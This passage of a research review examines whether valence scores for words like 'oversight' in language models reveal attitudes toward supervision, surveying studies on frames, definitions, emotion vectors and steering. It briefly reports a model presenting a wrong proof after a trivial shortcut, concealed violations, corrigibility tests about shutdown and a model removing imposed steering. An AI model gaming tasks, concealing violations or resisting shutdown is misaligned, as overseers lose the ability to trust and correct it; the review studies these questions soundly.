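$$D(f \,\|\, f_1) = \sum_x P(x \mid f)\,\log\frac{P(x \mid f)}{P(x \mid f_1)}$$

The sum runs over every word $x$ in the vocabulary, and the result is zero if the two frames produce identical expectations. The distance from the reference was 0.56 for "Here is the ___", 1.04 for "The ___ is here" and 2.35 for "The ___ is a person". It was 4.70 for "The ___ is an engineer", one of two deliberately loaded frames. All nine neutral frames were closer to the reference than the loaded ones, so the label "neutral" has some merit. But the order partly changed when Delobelle and colleagues counted only gendered words such as "woman". One supposedly neutral frame, "The ___ is a ___", then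 had a distance of 0.83, compared with 0.72 for "The ___ is a nurse with superior technical skills".

A frame can thus be close to neutral in general and still affect the property under study. Delobelle and colleagues studied gender, and a frame that is neutral about gender may not be neutral about valence. Researchers have to check neutrality for each property, for instance by placing words of known valence in the frame.

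An article can also change the meaning of "oversight". "This is an oversight" almost always refers to a mistake, while "This is oversight" more naturally refers to supervision. A script that automatically adds "a" or "an" before every noun would therefore select the mistake sense without adding any emotional words.

### Frames with a sentiment of their own

Other researchers gave their frames a known sentiment on purpose, to see how much of it reached the word. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, introduced the Valence-Assessing Semantics Test. It scores each word with the word embedding association test, then correlates the scores with human valence ratings. They applied it mainly to the 12-layer version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, in four settings:

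- In the random setting, each word appeared in a sentence drawn from Reddit.
- In the bleached setting, every word appeared in "This is ___".
- In the aligned setting, the frame matched the word's human rating. A highly rated word went into "It is very pleasant to think of ___", and a word with a low rating into "It is very unpleasant to think of ___".
- In the misaligned setting, these frames were swapped, so "sunshine" would follow "very unpleasant". Words rated near the middle kept a frame saying that they were neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

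In layer 8, the random, bleached and misaligned settings agreed with human ratings almost equally well, with correlations within .01 of each other. In layer 11, they had separated:

| Setting | Correlation at layer 11 | Correlation at layer 12 | Layer 12 after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | .77 | .42 | .85 |
| Bleached | .76 | .32 | .76 |
| Random | .72 | .17 | .58 |
| Misaligned | .55 | .14 | .54 |

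These figures are for 399 words, most of them clearly pleasant or unpleasant. The misaligned setting is the most informative. If the frame alone had determined the score, pleasant words would have scored low and unpleasant words high, giving a strongly negative correlation. The correlation was .55, so in GPT-2 the words mostly kept their own sentiment, but the frames pulled them noticeably the other way. With the same model and sentences, a researcher could find little sentiment from the frame at layer 8 and much more at layer 11.

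The low correlations at layer 12 have a different cause. Eight of the 768 numbers in each hidden state made up more than 80 percent of its length, so they dominated the cosine similarities. Wolfe and Caliskan subtracted the average hidden state and removed the eight directions along which the hidden states varied most. This restored most of the agreement with human ratings, as the last column shows. The removed directions carried information about grammar and the next word. The top layer therefore still contained valence information despite its low raw score, and the poor result in the bleached setting wasn't due to the sentiment of the frame.

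The pattern across layers was different in other models. In XLNet, another left-to-right model, the settings were most alike at layer 4 and least alike at layer 11. In RoBERTa, which also uses the words after the blank, the settings differed from the first layer onward.

The top layer is a poor default in newer models too. Tikhomirova and Wulff tested models as large as Qwen3-32B and found that the final layer was never the best for predicting any of their 58 word properties. In their five left-to-right models, under 1 percent of the best results came from the last fifth of the layers. Sun and colleagues, who scored isolated words in Llama 3.1 8B, found the highest correlation with human valence ratings at layer 6 of 32. But neither study used sentence frames that clash with the word, so neither measured how the sentiment added by context changes from layer to layer.

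VAST also does not examine how context selects among a word's senses. Wolfe and Caliskan note that studying words with several meanings would require lists that rate each sense separately. Their "pleasant" and "unpleasant" frames do little to settle what a word means, so the experiment is a fairly clean test of the sentiment that context adds.

### Invented words

An invented word has no everyday senses to choose between, so a sentence can only add sentiment to it. Waal and Cassani (2025), in *Is a cute puyfred cute?*, used such words to separate the effect of a word's letters on its sentiment from the effect of the sentence around it. They started from 1,500 invented words that people had rated for valence, and trained a regression on real words to predict valence from a model's starting vectors.

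The regression's predictions for the invented words correlated with the human ratings at .33 to .41 across five models, so even a meaningless string has some valence of its own. This may be partly because the strings resemble real words, since people who see "toutured" probably think of "tortured". But the correlations were still .30 to .39 for 309 words without such a close neighbour. A much simpler regression using only letter counts did better on these words, at .55, so much of the signal is in the spelling.

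Waal and Cassani then put 51 invented words into each of 100 sentences, ranging from very negative to very positive. One sentence was "A nauseating stench from the trashy slaughterhouse created a lot of [invented word]." The invented word always came last, so left-to-right models could use the whole sentence. For each combination, they subtracted the word's predicted valence in isolation from its predicted valence in the sentence.

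In multilingual BERT, GPT-2 Medium and Llama 3.2 1B, the sentence's valence largely determined the change in a word's measured valence. A positive sentence made any invented word more positive, and the word's own valence had no significant separate effect. In RoBERTa, the word's own valence mattered too, and the shift was greatest when word and sentence clashed. The English version of BERT had no clear pattern. The simple model above, in which a frame adds the same amount of sentiment to every word, describes some language models better than others.

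The size and sign of these changes are hard to interpret because Waal and Cassani fitted the regression to starting vectors but applied it to hidden states that had passed through the layers. In Llama, the estimated changes ranged from about 0 to 180, although the human ratings span fewer than ten points. In English BERT, they were all around −6, which would mean that even cheerful sentences made every word much more negative. The comparison between positive and negative sentences is more trustworthy than the individual values, since a constant error affects both kinds of sentence equally.

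Words also affected the measured sentiment of the sentences around them. In a further experiment, Waal and Cassani predicted the valence of whole sentences and compared versions containing an invented word with versions containing neutral real words. In multilingual BERT and GPT-2, a negative-sounding invented word slightly lowered the predicted valence of a positive sentence. Real negative words lowered it more.

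An invented word could serve as a control for "oversight". If its measured sentiment rises as much in the same sentence, sentiment added by the context is enough to explain the rise. But an invented word would probably overstate how much the context adds to "oversight", because a familiar word has a stronger sentiment of its own. That may be why words in GPT-2 kept so much of their own sentiment in Wolfe and Caliskan's misaligned frames. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies used different versions of GPT-2 and different measurements.

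### Definitions

The most direct way to settle a word's meaning is to define it, as in "In this report, 'oversight' means supervision." But the usual meaning can continue to influence the model. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, tested this with prompts that gave familiar words temporary meanings. One stated that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", then asked for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer was "forest", while the usual meaning favoured "hospital". For a prompt $x$, the score compares the probabilities of the target $t$ and the distractor $d$:

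$$S(x) = \log P(t \mid x) - \log P(d \mid x)$$

As a control, Wang replaced "doctor" with a word with only weak associations, such as "class", and kept everything else the same. Interference is the control score minus the score with the familiar word. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, the score was 16.78 with "class" and 8.03 with "doctor". The model favoured "forest" over "hospital" in both cases, by about 19 million to 1 with "class" and about 3,000 to 1 with "doctor", so looking only at which answer came first would have missed the difference.

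Average interference was positive in all 11 model versions, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. The cases most like "oversight" are those where the definition gives a meaning the word already has, such as "jaguar" for the car. Interference in that group, which also included names, averaged 2.66, enough to reduce the odds of the correct answer by a factor of about 14. For technical definitions, such as "thread" meaning a process, it averaged 2.54. In both groups, interference was greater when the model had a stronger preference for the familiar answer before it was given a definition. Larger and instruction-tuned models had less interference. The largest model had only 9 billion parameters, so current chatbots may do better.

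These figures describe the model's outputs, not its hidden states, a caveat that *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) makes about its own experiments with redefined words. Completion probabilities can't show whether an instruction changed how the model interprets the old word or only made it more likely to output the new one.

Wang's other experiment, on hidden states, suggests that the new meaning isn't stored in one place. In five small models, Wang copied hidden states from the control prompt into prompts that defined a word as its opposite, such as "small" meaning "big". Copying the states at three positions (the defined word, the defining word and the later use of the defined word) restored 92 to 106 percent of the lost preference for the correct answer. The best pair of positions restored 59 to 89 percent. A probe that reads only the later "oversight"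 may therefore miss part of what the definition changed.

A definition also adds its own sentiment. "Oversight means careful supervision that protects the public" specifies the same sense as "oversight means supervision", but adds the positive words "careful" and "protects". Even the shorter definition contains "supervision", which has its own typical sentiment.

### Sentences from real text

Real sentences avoid the artificial wording of frames and definitions, and they usually settle which sense of a word applies. But their topic and mood also add sentiment. Averaging over many sentences reduces the part of this added sentiment that varies randomly. If it has a standard deviation of 0.5 across sentences (an invented figure), the average over 50 independent sentences has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.07$. Averaging doesn't remove the sentiment that the sentences share. If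 people mostly write about oversight after something has gone wrong, and such sentences add −0.2 on average, that −0.2 remains however many sentences a researcher averages.

Tikhomirova and Wulff found that hidden states averaged over 50 web sentences predicted word properties better than hidden states from the question "What is the meaning of the word ___?" They doubted that the gain was worth the extra computation. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, found the reverse when they compared hidden states with the models' own word associations.

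Schiekiera and colleagues gave eight instruction-tuned models two tasks with the same 5,000 nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model received a cue word and 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to the cue. Each cue went through 313 rounds, enough to pair it with each of the other nouns once. In the free-association task, the model produced five words associated with the cue, 126 times per cue. Two words count as similar in behaviour if they lead to similar responses.

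The researchers then took the hidden state for each noun in four contexts: 50 web sentences (averaged), the question about meaning, and the instructions for each of the two tasks. They left the candidates out of the forced-choice instructions. Across 500,000 pairs of words, they measured how well the similarity of the two words' hidden states tracked the similarity of the responses to those words. The correlations below are averages over all models and layers.

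| Context for the hidden state | Match with forced choice | Match with free association |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice instructions | .46 | .20 |
| Free-association instructions | .46 | .20 |
| "What is the meaning of the word ___?" | .43 | .18 |
| Average over 50 web sentences | .35 | .14 |

The task instructions matched behaviour best, but the short question came close. The instructions' advantage may partly reflect their similarity to the prompts that produced the associations. That similarity can't fully explain the results, because the averaged states also did worse when Schiekiera and colleagues compared them with FastText, a set of fixed word vectors that involves no prompt (.15, compared with .21 for the other contexts). They suggest that averaging over natural sentences mixes senses and topics, which obscures the word itself.

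The studies also measured different things. Tikhomirova and Wulff fitted a regression for each property, which can ignore parts of the hidden state that don't help predict that property. Schiekiera and colleagues compared hidden states by cosine similarity, so differences in topic affect their results too. Human ratings also favour the average across sentences, because both reflect a word's everyday uses. To measure "oversight" in its AI safety sense, a researcher would need to average only sentences that use the word that way.

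The best layer also depended on the context. The match with forced choice peaked about 30 percent of the way through the layers for the three prompts, but about 72 percent for averaged sentences. A researcher who switches from a prompt to averaged sentences and keeps the same layer could therefore mistake a difference in depth for an effect of context. Schiekiera and colleagues didn't include bare words, and they studied similarity in general, so their ranking may not hold for valence.

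Context affects the valence direction as well as the word's measured sentiment. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, stories written by Gemma gave cleaner valence directions in both models than stories written by Apertus did.

### Which token to read

The sentiment that context adds to a word also depends on where in the sentence a researcher measures it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* that models collect sentiment information at tokens that have no sentiment of their own, such as commas, full stops and names.

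One experiment on Pythia 2.8B used short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, ending with a question about how one of them feels about an invitation. It replaced parts of the model's computation for "Jack loves parties" with those for "Jack hates parties" and measured how far the model's preference for the right emotion fell. Making the replacement only at the phrases before the commas reduced that preference by 38 percent. Making it only at the commas and full stops reduced it by 37 percent, so the punctuation mattered about as much as the words that expressed the feeling. The effect of the full stops grew when irrelevant text followed each character's preference. With 22 extra tokens, the full stops mattered 15 percent more than the phrases.

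The pattern also appeared in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues took correctly classified reviews that contained commas and removed the variation along the model's sentiment direction. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 percent. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

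This is another reason to take the reading at "oversight" itself rather than at the end of the sentence. Averaging the hidden states of all tokens doesn't avoid the problem, because the average includes the punctuation. Delobelle and colleagues found that bias scores varied less between frames when they read the tested word's own token than when they used BERT's special token for the whole text. But attention can still carry sentiment from an earlier comma or name to the word, so even this reading can include sentiment added by the context.

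How much punctuation matters depends on the model. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) found that commas, articles and other minor tokens carry a surprising amount of context, and that removing them lowers performance on knowledge and long-text tests. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary et al., 2025) tested three models trained to answer logic questions by setting hidden states to zero. Full stops and question marks were necessary and sufficient for good performance in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24, and none of Gemma's. Because the test concerned logic, it doesn't rule out that Gemma stores sentiment on punctuation, and Tigges and colleagues did find the sentiment pattern in Gemma models.

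Negation can also change the sign of a score read at the word itself. In "You never fail", GPT-2's score for "fail" is negative in the first layers and positive several layers later. The phrase as a whole is praise, but "fail" keeps its meaning and "never" is not a pleasant word, so neither a different sense nor the mood of nearby words explains the change. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 such negated phrases, and the sign changed between layers 1 and 10 in at least 26 of them with each of three methods for finding the sentiment direction. Sentences about oversight often contain similar constructions, such as "without oversight" and "a lack of oversight". A contextual test that mixes them with sentences such as "the agency provides oversight" may average scores that the negation has pushed in opposite directions.

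## The sentiment of a word and the model's attitude to what it names

After researchers specify which sense of "oversight" they mean and subtract the sentiment from its context, they still have to decide what the remaining score is evidence of. People use valence scores to support three different claims: that a word has pleasant or unpleasant associations, that a passage describes something good or bad, and that the model favours or disfavours the thing described.

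A word's sentiment, the sentiment of the passage it appears in, and the model's attitude to what the word names can all differ, and none determines the others. An invented example is "Under the regulator's close oversight, engineers found the cracked valve before anyone was hurt." The word "oversight" has negative associations if most people use it for mistakes, but the sentence describes something good. The model reading it may be indifferent to supervision, choosing a job with a human checker as often as the same job without one.

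### From a negative score to a dislike

To get from "the word 'oversight' scores negative" to "the model dislikes oversight", a researcher needs all of these premises:

1. The score lies below a sensible zero by more than its margin of error.
2. The hidden state carries the supervision sense of the word.
3. The negative value comes from that sense and not from the words around it.
4. The direction measures how good or bad the thing is, and not another property that tends to accompany unpleasant text, such as danger or wrongdoing.
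5. The evaluation belongs to the model, and not just to the people who wrote its training text or to a character in the passage.
6. The evaluation affects what the model does when someone actually supervises it.

Even if each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is only $0.8^6 \approx 0.26$. The conclusion could still be true if a premise is false. For example, a model could dislike supervision even if the word's negative score came entirely from its "mistake" sense.

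To predict how a complaint about inspectors will continue, a model has to represent that the complainer finds inspections unpleasant. It can do this without having any attitude of its own toward inspections, just as it can represent that cats dislike baths.

### Words and the things they stand for

A score for "shutdown" is measured while a model reads the word, without any actual shutdown. Wentworth (2023), in *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, warns against confusing symbols with what they refer to. In his example, a user tells a model that it needs to be shut down to change its goals, and asks for its consent. The model agrees, and a fictional researcher takes this to show corrigibility, meaning that the model lets people correct or stop it.

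Wentworth answers that the user never tried to shut anything down. Someone who wanted to would press a reset button or kill the process, and corrigibility depends on what the system would do then. He also describes a test in which a researcher runs a system that plans in ordinary language and acts through software tools, pauses it, and writes into its stored observations that the user is trying to shut it down. If the system then plans to allow the shutdown and carries out the plan, he counts that as evidence that this particular system is corrigible.

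In the comments on Wentworth's post, TurnTrout objected that the model's answer is still evidence, because a model that says it would allow a shutdown is more likely to allow one than a model that says it wouldn't. One reply concerned standards of reporting rather than the strength of the evidence. If psychologists ask people how often they have done something, the study's title should state how many *report* having done it.

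Both points carry over to valence scores. A negative score for "oversight" may be some evidence of a dislike, but the evidence can be very weak. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in five dislikes supervision, and that 75 percent of those models give the bare word a negative score. Suppose 70 percent of the other models do too, because the "mistake" sense lowers the score either way. Then

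$$P(\text{dislikes} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.75}{0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.15}{0.71} \approx 0.21$$

The measurement raises the probability that the model dislikes supervision from 20 to 21 percent. It would be accurate to report that the model gives this word a negative score, but not that the model dislikes supervision.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Some studies connect valence inside a model to its choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude write short stories in which a character experiences the emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 in total.

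For each emotion, they averaged Claude's hidden states over each story from the 50th token on, when the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged across the stories. They subtracted the average over all emotions from the result. They then applied the same kind of cleaning as Berg and Kaiser, removing enough of the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts to account for half of that variation.

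The main axis along which the 171 vectors differ correlated at .81 with human valence ratings across the 45 emotions that had ratings. The vectors come from stories about characters, so they start out as measures of what a passage conveys.

Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the dose, from safe to dangerous, in the user message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The activity of the emotion vectors at the last token before Claude's reply varied with the dose. In another version, the user feels great, reports that the pain is gone and asks for help getting more Tylenol. At the digit that distinguishes 1,000 mg from 8,000 mg, the early layers show no clear difference. In later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose despite the user's cheerful words, and the gap is especially large just before the reply.

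The usual sentiment of the words can't explain this result, because the two prompts differ only in one digit. The result is good evidence that the vectors respond to whether a passage describes something dangerous. It gives no evidence about Claude's attitude to Tylenol, which appears in both prompts.

#### Sixty-four activities

The preference test comes closer to measuring an attitude. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, ranging from helpful to unsafe, and asked Claude which it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" 1374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" 583.

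They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors on the words describing it. Activity of the "blissful" vector correlated at .71 with the Elo scores, and activity of the "hostile" vector at −.74. These correlations could arise without the model liking or disliking anything. For example, a developer can train a model to turn down fraud, and a description of fraud also conveys hostility, so the vector's activity would correlate with the model's choice even if neither affected the other.

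To test whether the vectors affect the choices, Sofroniew and colleagues split the activities into two halves and added an emotion vector only at the words describing one half. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would choose that activity about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the steering effects correlated at .85 with the original correlations between vector activity and preference.

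This supports the claim that represented emotion influences which activities Claude picks. The steering may work by changing what Claude takes the activity to be like, so that spreadsheets seem more enjoyable. Claude also only names an option and never performs the activity, which is the gap between words and actions that Wentworth describes. The more important limit for "oversight" is that every activity was a phrase with a clear meaning, such as "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings". How strongly a vector activates on such a phrase predicts something about Claude's choices, but the test included no single words with competing senses.

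#### Whose emotion the vectors represent

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors are mostly local. They represent the emotion relevant to the current stretch of text, whoever has it, and don't by themselves track how Claude or anyone else feels. In eight prompts where the user's emotion should differ from that of a suitable reply, readings at the end of the user's message and just before the reply correlated at only .11. The readings just before the reply predicted the reply's emotion well (.87).

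Vectors built from dialogues distinguished the current speaker from the other speaker, but not the AI from the human. When the researchers replaced the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got nearly the same vectors. They also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hides it or discusses something else. It did well on held-out dialogues of the same kinds, but on ordinary documents the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content. The researchers suggest that any lasting emotional state takes a form their linear probes can't detect.

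A model can arrange emotions by valence before anyone has trained it to have an assistant's preferences, which is a further reason for caution. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the extraction with 205,200 new stories on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was trained only to predict text. The main axis correlated with human valence ratings at .72, close to Claude's .81.

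Hollowell also examined where in a text each vector is most active. Even when the text contained the vector's own emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time, and at least 52 percent of the vectors peaked on tokens that don't express a concept. So an emotion vector can describe a passage well even though its reading at any one word reveals little about that word.

### Emotions or situations

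In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) challenges the idea that the vectors measure emotions at all, and proposes that models represent features of situations, such as how tight the constraints are, how likely it is that someone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would pick up some of these features. On this view, steering with "desperate" works because it moves the model toward "an agent running out of options".

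The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model than Sonnet 4.5, reports a test of task preferences. Across models, the activity of emotion vectors on preferred tasks correlated with arousal at .35 to .43, but with valence only at −.14 to .22. Anthropic concluded that the vectors tracked engagement more than positive feeling. It is therefore hard to assume that the pattern in Sonnet 4.5, with "blissful" at .71 and "hostile" at −.74, will hold in other models and for other tasks.

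Peiris also cites an episode in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during the attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial shortcut, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" replaced it as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris reads this as a change of situation, from having no way forward to having one. In other tests, positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions, while both "paranoia" and "perfectionist" reduced them. Since "perfectionist" is a personality trait, a careful, risk-aware situation can explain both reductions.

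Other parts of the critique are weaker. Peiris argues that if desperation caused cheating on tasks, steering with "desperate" should have produced visibly desperate text, but it didn't. However, people can act desperately while sounding composed, and Sofroniew and colleagues found a separate representation for situations where a character stays outwardly calm. The situational account is also flexible, since one can find a suitable situation for almost any behaviour after the fact.

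Peiris proposes a test that could separate the two accounts, which is to measure the emotion vectors in episodes where the model concealed a violation. Anthropic had studied these episodes using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many narrower components. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while features for concealment were active, the structure behind the behaviour would lie outside the emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. In their paper, they acknowledge that details of the stories may confound the vectors, and they say they draw no conclusion about subjective experience.

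Evidence from smaller models fits either account. Khan and colleagues trained classifiers only on a text's scores along eight emotion directions in two Qwen models. These classifiers labelled tweets as positive or negative with 88.7 and 90.7 percent accuracy, but classifiers that used the whole hidden state did better. The researchers also used emotion scores to correct the models' own answers on 20,000 Amazon reviews, which didn't consistently beat a correction without the scores. They conclude that their results don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism.

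The dispute matters for "oversight" because Peiris lists the likelihood of monitoring among the properties a model may represent. Stories about people under surveillance often involve suspicion and fear. A negative score for "oversight" in a passage about monitored agents could therefore mean only that the model has detected this kind of story.

### Choices when the text stays the same

Even a clear link between valence and choice may depend on visible words, since a model can choose a place because its own description made the place sound nice. Berg and Kaiser separated this effect from any effect of hidden states alone. They told a model that it was visiting two zones with meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and had it write a few sentences about each zone on six occasions. During visits to one zone, they steered the model along their valence direction. Then they switched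 the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

As a model reads, it stores vectors computed from its hidden states for use at later tokens, in what engineers call the KV cache. Berg and Kaiser measured the choice under a given cache $c$ as a margin between the steered zone $S$ and the unsteered zone $U$:

$$m(c) = \log p_S(c) - \log p_U(c)$$

To isolate the effect of the words, the researchers had the model reread its own text without steering and measured the margin again. More positive steering had produced more positive descriptions, and the descriptions alone made the steered zone more popular. The original cache, which kept traces of steering, usually added a further effect.

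In the stricter version, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then applied steering only while it reread the passages about one zone, and compared the two caches:

$$\Delta m = m(c_{\text{steered}}) - m(c_{\text{unsteered}})$$

Both terms of $\Delta m$ use exactly the same text. In a made-up example, if steering moved the two probabilities from 50 and 50 percent to 60 and 40 percent, $\Delta m$ would be $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. In OLMo-2-32B, $\Delta m$ rose steadily with the signed strength of the steering, and steering along random directions had much smaller effects.

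The result held in five of the seven models but was weak or absent in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Berg and Kaiser also asked the models which zone they would avoid. When the answers to both questions were combined, the valence direction had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. But in Qwen3-32B the effect came entirely from the question about avoiding, and in Gemma it shrank at the highest strengths. Gemma also tended to avoid any steered zone, whichever way the steering pointed.

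#### Value attached to the place

These results support the premise that valence in hidden states can guide choice without help from words, but they don't show that the valence is the model's own. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered three models while they read about her visits. This moved the models' choices about as much as steering them during their own visits did, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99. Steering also moved their predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least as much as it moved their own preferences. The valence apparently became a property of the zone that anyone choosing would take into account.

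The effect also depends on training. Berg and Kaiser compared four stages of OLMo-2-32B and found little effect in the base model. Most of it appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But the valence directions were nearly identical at all four stages, with cosine similarities close to 1. A base model could therefore give "oversight" about the same valence score as the finished model, even though its choices depend much less on valence.

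In a last experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to remove steering that the researchers had imposed. It did so on about 35 percent of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4 to 5 percent under positive steering and 7 percent under random directions. When given a tool to apply strong positive steering to itself, it used the tool in 13.5 percent of conversations, not significantly more than the 10 percent in which it tried the tool after no steering. Of the study's results, these come closest to showing a like or dislike in the model's actions, but they cover only one model, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of hidden states from that of the text written under steering.

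The researchers always added valence artificially, at strengths up to the highest that kept the text coherent. It remains unknown how much a naturally occurring score at a word like "oversight" affects a later choice.

### Training a model to prefer "grapefruit"

Another approach is to give a model a known preference and see whether a probe finds it. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in *The Value Axis*, using a direction for "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of how likely the model's current course is to achieve its goal. They built the direction from 300 artificial conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and gets +1 or −1 as feedback. The direction is the average difference between hidden states just after and just before the rewritten text satisfies the rule, once the model knows the rule.

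The researchers then used DPO to train 50 versions of the model to pick one word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The preferred word had the highest value on its list in 21 percent of trials before training, about the rate expected by chance, and in 36.2 percent after training. When they placed the words in ordinary sentences written as the model's own reply, the increase for the preferred word was about 25 times the increase for control words.

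Jiang and colleagues take the axis to reflect the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable the word is. The value of a preferred word didn't rise in the same way when the word appeared in the user's message, and steering an option's value in that message didn't make the model pick it more often. The trained models also wrote fewer code comments when told to use their preferred words as names in the code, as they did when steered toward high value.

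The experiment also shows how a probe can miss a preference. Each model had been trained to choose one word, but in almost two thirds of the trials another word had the highest value. Value here isn't valence, so the miss rate doesn't apply to valence directions. Still, a researcher who probed only the user's message would have found little trace of the trained preference, and nobody knows in advance where a model's view of supervision would show up, if it has one.

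### Kinds of goodness

A positive score may also measure a different kind of goodness from the one intended. A kind act, an expensive watch and a grammatical sentence are good in different ways, and Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish these in *Value Entanglement*. They wrote 68 sentences in which moral goodness and grammatical correctness varied independently, and another 68 in which the moral quality of an act varied independently of the price of an object in the background. They asked models to rate each property on a scale from −10 to +10.

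| Model | Grammar ratings and human morality ratings | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Economic ratings and human morality ratings | Economic ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .56 | .70 | .46 | .31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .43 | .74 | .73 | .24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .37 | .48 | .37 | .26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | .15 | .88 | .25 | .37 |
| GPT-4o mini | .12 | .96 | .00 | .48 |
| Gemini 2.0 | .07 | .93 | −.04 | .41 |

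In the table, human judgements of the two properties in the first set of sentences were almost uncorrelated (.05). Qwen nevertheless gave the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar rating of −3.77. Its economic ratings of objects by themselves also correlated well with price (.78), but in sentences about a good or bad act, they followed the morality of the act much more closely than the price.

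GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept grammar and morality separate, so newer models may not mix the two in their answers. Embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn text into single vectors, still mixed them. The hidden states of all three open models tested did too, including those of Mistral, whose grammar ratings were close to normal. A model can therefore give sensible ratings even when its hidden states, which a valence probe reads, mix grammar and morality.

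Cho and colleagues improved Qwen's economic ratings by reversing the part of its hidden states that lay along a moral direction, which raised the ratings' correlation with prices from .20 to as much as .55. The correlation between moral and economic scores in the hidden states also changed sign with depth. In Qwen, it ranged from +.37 in an early layer to −.80 in a middle one.

Cho and colleagues didn't test a valence direction, but many such directions come from contrasting good material with bad material that differs from it in several ways at once. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues, for example, included "abuse" and "jail" among their unpleasant words. If "oversight" scores positive in a passage about AI safety, the score may reflect moral approval of supervising dangerous technology. A person can approve of tax inspections without enjoying them, and a model's score could combine approval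 and enjoyment in unknown proportions.

### Counting emotional words inside a model

A metric that its developers posted on an online forum in August 2026 initially goes back to counting words instead of using a valence direction. The Jacobian lens turns hidden states into ranked lists of words. The metric counts how often words from a "distress" list and a "flourishing" list appear in the top ten, then subtracts the distress score from the flourishing score.

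The developers paired each of 105 tasks with a positive, a neutral and a distressing opening. Positive openings emphasized plenty of time and low stakes, while distressing ones contained threats to retire or replace the model if it failed. Each pairing had four versions, three with a sentence giving the user a good, neutral or bad mood and one without. This made 1,260 prompts. The developers took their readings at the opening.

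One check tested whether the lens was repeating words from the prompt. Counted words that did not appear in the prompt outnumbered copied ones by 984 to 1. Another tested whether the score followed the user's mood. Threats against the model had 15 times as large an effect as a user's bad mood. Threats against the user or a third party raised the distress score less than threats against the model did. These results make it unlikely that the metric only counts gloomy words in the input.

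Neither check establishes what the counted words mean. If a prompt threatens to replace a model and the lens produces "obsolete" (an invented example), the word isn't copied, but it may only restate the threat. The developers report that "failure" appeared often when the threat was against the model. "Failure" can express distress, but it can also name the condition in the threat or a disk fault that the task is about. Pury's pager alerts contained "CRITICAL" for a similar reason. The lens returns single words without the sentence that would settle the question, so applying a fixed list to its output is another bare-word test, this time on words from inside the model.

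The choice of lists and layers adds to the concern. The developers drew up the lists after looking at lens output for random prompts, found fewer positive words than negative ones, and then chose the layers where listed words were most common. Settling the lists before the main test was sensible, but it doesn't ensure that a listed word has its emotional sense each time it appears. To check that, someone has to read a sample of the counted words alongside their prompts and judge which sense fits.

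The developers compared the metric with the models' own reports by asking each model to describe in one word how the first message "sat with" it: positive, neutral or distressed.

| Model | Self-report matched the opening | Metric matched the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 30.0% | 63.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 50.0% | 76.4% |

The metric did better on all three models, but both columns are scored against the kind of opening the developers wrote. A detector of threatening passages would score well whether or not the model was in anything like distress. A model that answers "neutral" after a threat may be hiding a bad state, or it may have recognised the threat without being in one, and the table would be the same in either case.

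## How to test whether a word-level finding holds in context

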